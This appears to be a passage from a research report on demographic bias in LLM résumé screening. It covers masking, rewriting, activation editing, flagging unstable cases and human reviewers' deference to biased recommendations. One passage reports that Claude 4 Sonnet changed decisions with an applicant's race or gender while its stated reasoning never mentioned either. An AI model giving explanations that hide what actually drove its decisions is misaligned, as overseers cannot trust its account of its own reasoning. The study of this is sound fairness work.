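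An extractor's output should also reveal less about a person's identity than the output of a model that invents a whole career. When the Bocconi researchers supplied detailed education and experience, the differences in content shrank, but the bias in evaluation remained.

To separate the two, let s(d, g) be the score for document d when the evaluator is told that the applicant's gender is g. Let d_w be a résumé written for a woman and d_m one written for a man. The difference between their scores is

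s(d_w, woman) − s(d_m, man) = [s(d_w, woman) − s(d_w, man)] + [s(d_w, man) − s(d_m, man)]

The first bracket is the effect of the label on an unchanged document, and the second is the effect of the text. Suppose a woman's résumé scores 70 with the correct label and 71 with a man's label, while the man's own résumé scores 73. Hiding gender from the evaluator removes the one-point label effect but leaves the two-point text effect. The Bocconi researchers found that both the label and the text affected scores, so masking the evaluator's input would fix only part of the problem.

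### A near-zero average with gaps in each occupation

The screening gap between men and women was close to zero when averaged over all 98 occupations. But in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. Where women hold more than 80% of jobs, they had an advantage of about 2.7%. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier audits contradicted one another because these opposite gaps cancel out.

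Auditors who pool occupations could mistake this pattern for symmetric instability. Nghiem and colleagues' résumé experiment covered 232 job titles, so some of the instability they found may consistently favor one group within particular jobs. On Creel and Hellman's view, that would be a more serious wrong, because a woman who applies only for jobs in a male-dominated trade would be disadvantaged every time.

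The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends continuing to monitor outcomes by group even when the input is masked. The Bocconi result suggests monitoring outcomes by occupation as well.

Instructing the models worked less well than hiding gender from them. Asking them to be neutral changed almost nothing, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. The models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower on average for women, or about $79 a month less on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name replaced the explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

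The overall direction of the bias may have changed during the project. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered a plan for 45,000 résumés that indicate the applicant is a woman, indicate the applicant is a man, or give no indication of gender. An earlier working paper by Elass and three Bocconi colleagues reported that models discriminated against women, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. Newer models or changes to the design could explain the difference from the published average.

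### Rewriting the document first

Simple masking deletes listed words from a document. A model can go further and rewrite the document to leave out anything that should not affect the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested this idea in their 2023 paper *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, using Llama 2 70B and 200 trivia questions to which a user had added a guess. The model answered 62.8% correctly with the guess in the prompt and 80.3% after rewriting, close to the 82.0% it reached with no guess added. On maths problems with an irrelevant sentence about the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

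Rewriting the prompt also made answers worse when it removed a correct guess by the user. Weston and Sukhbaatar considered keeping the original prompt alongside the rewrite in case the model had deleted something important, but the distracting text could then still affect the answer. Designers of a pipeline that separates fact extraction from evaluation must likewise decide whether to let the evaluator consult the source.

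When Christian and Mazor applied the idea to race and gender, their models did not reliably mask these details, so a rewriting step needs a check that the identity details are gone.

It also needs a check that the qualifications have stayed the same. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open models rewrite real résumés to fit real job postings, then ranked the résumés by similarity to the posting. After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 lost their places. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original résumé. Removing or replacing the unsupported content still left more than a third of the original top five displaced.

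These prompts were meant to produce a better match with the job, so a neutral redaction prompt should do less damage. But Pappalardo's result shows that after a checker removes every unsupported claim, the ranking may still depend on how a model phrased the supported ones. Deleting identifying words or copying passages into fixed fields gives the model fewer chances to rephrase the text.

### Race-blind charging in California

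California prosecutors first review a case with identity hidden, then review it again with identity revealed. Under section 741 of the state's Penal Code, in force since January 2025, a prosecutor's office removes information that indicates a suspect's race from police reports and criminal histories. Either software or staff who have no part in the charging decision can remove it. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed facts then decides whether the case should go ahead. In the second review, a prosecutor sees the full file and all the evidence, selects the specific charges, and can reverse the first decision. If the decision changes, the office must record the change and the reason. Offices can exempt some classes of crime.

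The final decision-maker can see the suspect's identity, which the evaluator in a split pipeline never can. But the procedure records what changes when the hidden information is restored. Suppose the second review changes "don't charge" to "charge" for 6% of Black suspects and 2% of white suspects. That difference would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove bias, because the second review can also include new evidence, such as video that nobody could redact.

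An employer could copy this procedure with a model by scoring Denise Reed's masked record first and her full résumé second. The comparison would be cleaner if the second call added only the masked details. The employer should also repeat both calls to measure how much the scores vary because of randomness in the model's output.

*Blind Justice* (Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, 2021), which predates the statewide rule, evaluated an earlier version of race-blind charging at a large American district attorney's office. The software masked race-related information in case narratives well enough that human readers had difficulty guessing the suspect's race. Charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had expected this because they had found little evidence that race affected the office's earlier decisions. The study shows that redaction is practical, but it can't show how much bias redaction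 would remove in an office that has some.

### Editing the model instead of the document

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, left the résumé intact and changed how the model processes it. At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations for texts about Black and White people differ, on average, along a particular direction. Karvonen and Marks located this direction and removed the differences along it:

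1. Average the activations for the two groups of texts at each layer. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups, b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩), where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

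If the group averages are 3 and 1 along u, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves every activation to 2 along u, so one that measures 2.7 loses 0.7, and the direction no longer carries information about race. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. They derived both directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short synthetic requests and tested the edit on 111 real résumés from information technology.

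Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture widened these gaps. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. After the open models were edited, their gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 across all tests.

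Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

For names alone, masking would work as well as editing and take less effort, but editing has a clearer advantage with proxies. In another test, the researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap too, even though it was derived from texts that signalled race in other ways. The colleges differ in more than race, but the success of a race-specific edit suggests that race caused much of the gap.

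After the edit, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither result shows that an edited model still prefers the better-qualified applicant. The reported gaps are also averages, which can hide individual decisions that shift in opposite directions and cancel out. The edit requires access to a model's internals, which employers don't have when they use a commercial service.

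The direction of the bias also varies between studies. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for jobs in information technology, whereas the Bocconi study found a penalty for women in the most male-dominated occupations, and Tan and colleagues found that shortlisting favoured men. The studies used different models, prompts and signals of gender. Adding points for one group could therefore worsen the bias in another setting. Masking and internal editing don't require knowing the direction in advance.

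Editing could also help in the extraction step, where masking is weakest. An extractor has to read the whole document, including any demographic proxies, and the edit might stop it from keeping different facts for different groups. Karvonen and Marks tested only yes-or-no decisions, so this remains a proposal. It would suit hiring better than medicine, where age or sex can be evidence that has to stay in the record.

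### Qualifications that reveal identity

Suppose Denise Reed's résumé had a sixth line, "Treasurer, Hillside Women's Rowing Club". The club's name is a proxy for gender, but the line is also her only evidence of budget responsibility, which is worth two points under the fixed formula for the clinic job. Those points raise her total from 5 to 7, and she gets an interview. If a filter deletes the whole line to hide her gender, her total stays at 5 and she doesn't get an interview.

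Masking the word "Women's" would solve this case, and so would an extractor that recorded "managed a sports club's budget". Extraction also works when no single word can be masked. For example, one set of details that Tan and colleagues wrote for Indian women combines the St. John Ambulance Brigade with visits to nursing home residents. They attached it to applications for every job, including nursing, where an employer could reasonably value both. A record could keep "first-aid experience" and "volunteer work with older people" and omit the organisation. Someone still has to decide how general the entry should be, since "first-aid experience" is less informative than "sergeant in an ambulance brigade".

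Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their résumé details may be relevant to a job, as when a robotics club suggests technical interest. They give two reasons to doubt that relevance explains the gaps. First, the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. Second, in four models they tested with résumés that differed only in the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often, although no advertisement required a particular language.

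The language test is less decisive than it looks, because in Singapore, where about three-quarters of the population is Chinese, an employer may value Mandarin in a nurse or a waiter without listing it as a requirement. An evidence record can generalise the name of a club, but it can't reduce Mandarin to "speaks a second language" when some patients need a nurse who speaks Mandarin. If the job involves such patients, the record needs a language field, and in Singapore that field alone was enough for a model to infer ethnicity almost perfectly.

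## Sending unstable cases to human reviewers

Masking leaves some problems unsolved, and the third suggestion from Nghiem and colleagues is to send the riskiest cases to a person. This helps only if the system finds the right cases and the person then decides more fairly than the model, and neither is guaranteed. A single repeated run misses most of these cases, and people often follow a biased recommendation.

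### Four ways to flag a case

| Method | The system flags a case when | Extra work per applicant | Demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Two runs on the same text differ too much | One more run | None |
| Name swap | Runs under different names differ too much | One run per test name | A list of names that signal race or gender |
| Extreme wording | The evaluation scores unusually high or low for agency or subjectivity | A text classifier | None |
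| Judge disagreement | Two models give the same text very different scores | A second judge | None |

None of these methods requires knowing the applicant's race or gender. Even a name swap needs only the test names, because the system can summarise Denise Reed's résumé under each of them. Nghiem and colleagues recommend flagging live applications without using demographic data, and comparing groups offline to check whether the flags work.

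They measured the first two methods and only suggested the others. Extreme wording is the easiest signal to check, but a low agency score may accurately describe a routine job. Two judges may disagree because one gives higher scores overall, and they may also agree because they share a bias. The 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested in Singapore, for instance, ranked the demographic groups in similar orders.

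Rerunning a model can't reveal a consistent bias. If the model gives Denise a 6 and Thomas a 7 every time, each person's scores match across runs and the system flags neither. The system would never flag anyone scored by Laya, the model in Ul Haq and colleagues' audit whose answers never varied between reruns.

Name swaps do detect this, but they also make a reviewer less necessary. An employer who has scored a résumé under eight test names can average the scores, and apart from noise, the average won't depend on the applicant's real name. Deleting the name has the same effect and takes one run instead of eight.

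### Large name effects and large noise usually coincide

Nghiem and colleagues compared the first two methods on 57,808 matched groups. They counted a group as at risk if the evaluative sentences for any two of its eight names differed by more than the tail threshold. They then checked whether the two runs for any single name also differed by more than that threshold.

| Model and measure | Groups at risk from name swaps | Groups with a large difference between repeated runs | Share of at-risk groups that repeated runs also flag |
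|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, agency | 29% | 21% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, agency | 27% | 21% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B, agency | 26% | 21% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, agency | 29% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini, subjectivity | 22% | 18% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, subjectivity | 25% | 21% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, subjectivity | 23% | 20% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, subjectivity | 24% | 20% | 82% |

The last column is about four times as high as the one before it, but the two would match if the two kinds of instability were unrelated. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that name swaps mostly affect résumés whose summaries were already unstable. This is plausible, but a single odd summary can put a group in both categories, because it differs both from the other run under the same name and from the summaries under other names.

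A group can also count as at risk without a name having caused the difference. Eight names form 28 pairs, so each group has 28 chances of a large difference between names but only eight of a large difference between repeated runs. More groups will therefore exceed the threshold on name swaps than on reruns, even if names have no effect on the model's output. For example, swapping the name changed GPT-4o-mini's agency scores no more than rerunning the model did, yet 29% of its groups count as at risk.

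### How much one repeated run can find

Nghiem and colleagues conclude from this overlap that repeating the run once under the same name "already flags roughly three-quarters of the high-risk pairs". The figures in the table don't support that, because they use the largest of eight differences, one for each name, which takes 16 summaries per résumé to produce. A real applicant has one name, so repeating the run once gives only one difference.

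The paper doesn't calculate how many at-risk cases a single difference would find, but its published rates put a ceiling on the answer. The tail threshold is the 95th percentile of the differences between repeated runs, so a single repeat flags about 5% of applicants by construction. Even if every flag is correct,

share of at-risk cases found ≤ share of applicants flagged / share of applicants at risk

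For Gemma's agency scores, this is 5% / 26%, or 19%. Across the eight combinations in the table, the ceiling ranges from 17% to 23%. (Qwen's subjectivity scores may be an exception. Many differences seem to fall exactly on the threshold, and counting those as flags would raise the flag rate to about 8% and the ceiling to about a third.)

Out of 1,000 applicants with summaries by Gemma, about 260 would be at risk on agency. One repeat would send 50 people to a reviewer and miss at least 210 of the 260. The number missed is probably close to 210, because nearly all the groups that repeated runs flag are also at risk. Multiplying Gemma's 26% by the 82% overlap gives 21%, which is also the share of all groups that repeated runs flag.

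An employer could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but reviewers would have more work. The ceilings in this table again assume that every flag is correct, which becomes less likely as the threshold falls.

| Agency scores | Ceiling when flagging 5% | Ceiling when flagging 10% | Applicants to flag to find three-quarters | Repeated runs that differ at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 34% | At least 22% | 72.4% |
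| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 37% | At least 20% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 38% | At least 20% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17% | 34% | At least 22% | 44.6% |

To find three-quarters of the at-risk cases, reviewers would have to read about one application in five, four times as many as at the original threshold. With Gemma, that would mean flagging almost every applicant whose two agency scores differ at all. No threshold would find that many using Gemma's subjectivity scores, because only 5.2% of repeated runs differ. Flagging every difference would find at most 23% of the at-risk cases.

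Running the model more often under the same name would find more cases, but would take proportionally more compute. Eight repeated pairs might come close to the published overlap, although Nghiem and colleagues didn't test this. The repeats would still miss the groups in which only name swaps produced a large difference, which include the clearest candidates for a real name effect.

It would also make sense for an employer to run the whole pipeline twice and flag anyone whose interview decision changes, rather than compare the tone of one sentence, as Nghiem and colleagues did. Differences in tone explained less than a fifth of the variation in their judges' scores. Flagging changed decisions would catch applicants near the cut-off, for whom instability matters most.

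### Does flagging treat groups equally?

A system that sends unstable cases to reviewers can widen the gap between groups even if the reviewers correct every mistake they see. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20 qualified men and 20 qualified women. Its results are unstable for 15 of the men and 5 of the women, and reviewers reverse those rejections. Five men and 15 women remain wrongly rejected, although the model made the same number of mistakes for each group.

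Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of effect in image and text classifiers. Their models gave an answer only when they were confident enough and otherwise abstained, which in practice would mean passing the case to a person. For a yes-or-no question, they defined confidence as

c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to its preferred answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, 0.6 gives 0.20 and 0.9 gives 1.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer the last case and abstain on the other two.

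The researchers chose five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It tends to fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some not yet diagnosed or treated.

Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped much less for the group on which each model was least accurate. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. Within that group, the model was more likely to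 be wrong when it was more confident.

These percentages don't apply to hiring, because most of the groups weren't demographic and low confidence isn't the same as instability between runs. But the same mechanism applies, because reviewers aren't alerted when a model is consistently wrong about a group. The penalty for women that the Bocconi study found in male-dominated occupations could go unflagged this way.

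Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstaining improved these models' accuracy for all groups. But that training requires group labels, and employers who use a commercial model can't retrain it.

Flagging could also send some groups to human review more often than others. Older applicants might be one such group, because résumés with more jobs produced more tail cases. The extra review could give them a second chance or only delay a decision. Checking whether the flag treats groups equally requires demographic data, even though flagging a case does not.

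### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Nghiem and colleagues had no HR professionals in their study, so it can't show what a reviewer would do with a flagged case. However, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human review removes racial bias. They recruited 528 people online in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for an interview. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with all four matched on quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers used names and student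 or cultural organisations to signal race.

Participants first chose candidates without AI recommendations. They then did three more tasks with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés. The severely biased recommendations were either all white candidates or all non-white candidates. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

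| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the system's preferences almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the recommendations favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants resisted severe bias slightly but still followed it in 85% to 91% of cases. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor also shifted strongly towards those candidates. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference.

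Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking the test first seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The study's design probably exaggerates how much people defer to AI. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. They also had little time and no real vacancy to fill. But reviewers of unstable cases will often face close calls too, since a small change in score is most likely to change the decision near the cut-off.

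Professionals deferred much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but bias still affected their decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions about which of two applicants to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game about repaying a loan. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

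About a third of the professionals had no AI support. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

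Without AI, the professionals favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair AI and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Weak influence was therefore enough to reverse the gender gap, despite the warning. The European Commission (2025) concludes that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

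The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as people overriding a fair system to suit themselves. So a reviewer can add bias to a case as well as remove it.

The difference in compliance between the two experiments has several possible explanations. The professionals had money at stake, saw the reasons for each grade and compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had other grounds for choosing, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had few. Neither experiment included cases that a system had flagged as unstable, and a warning about a particular case might work better than a general one.

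Recruiters may not notice AI's influence. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), based on interviews with 22 recruiters, describes a gap between the autonomy they believe they have and the influence AI has on their work. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few experiments compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

### Readers who see only the summary

A reviewer who gets a summary without its source cannot tell whether the model has changed the tone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries had a different sentiment from their source in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models they tested. They also report that reading AI summaries of product reviews, rather than the reviews themselves, made people 32% more likely to buy.

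UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original review. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

This shows how much a reframed summary can influence a reader, but not how much a typical one does, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that such examples are rare. GPT-4o-mini labeled each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the four models and 21% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini.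 Only 1.4% to 2.2% changed from negative to positive.

The experiment had readers choose headsets and radios and included no demographic groups, but it suggests that a reviewer needs the source as well as the summary. A hiring manager who reads only that Denise Reed "would suit a supporting role" can't tell that she was "ready to run a clinic" in another run's summary.

### What the reviewer should see

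A review screen should start with the evidence record, because a reviewer who reads a verdict first may look for facts that fit it. Each entry should link to the passage that supports it, so the reviewer can check the extraction. The name should stay hidden at this stage, since the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The supporting passages may still contain demographic proxies, so the screen should open one passage at a time.

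A split pipeline can also show the reviewer which facts were unstable. Suppose two runs of the extractor agree on everything in Reed's record except staff management, which one run recorded as "led a team of eight" and the other as "not stated". The reviewer reads the source line, "Scheduled shifts for eight receptionists", and only has to decide whether that counts as management. With two prose summaries, the reviewer would first have to work out which of many differences matter.

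The reviewer should then record a score before seeing the model's evaluation, much as Kahneman's army interviewers rated six attributes before making an overall judgement. In many flagged cases, it may be best to leave the evaluation out, because one that changes from run to run contains little information but can still sway the reviewer. If the employer wants to show it, showing both versions at least keeps the reviewer from mistaking either one for a stable result.

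None of the experiments on readers and reviewers tests this order. Wilson and colleagues showed résumés and recommendations together, Gaudeul and colleagues put the grades next to the applicants' characteristics, and Alessa and colleagues gave people either the review or the summary. Pinzauti and Profeti (2026) used a design that would suit the question, in which 36 participants read short articles with an AI summary before, alongside or after the text. Researchers could adapt it to hiring by showing the model's evaluation before, alongside or after the evidence record and measuring how often reviewers' decisions change when the name in the original document changes.

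Reviewers also need rules for overriding the model, and professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre asked for them. An employer can log each override with its reason, as California prosecutors must, and compare overrides between groups. Human review may only replace one kind of inconsistency with another, so giving some cases to two reviewers would show how much their decisions vary.

Reviewers should also receive some unflagged cases, chosen at random and mixed in with the flagged ones. Otherwise the employer will never learn about applicants whom the model treats unfairly in the same way every time.
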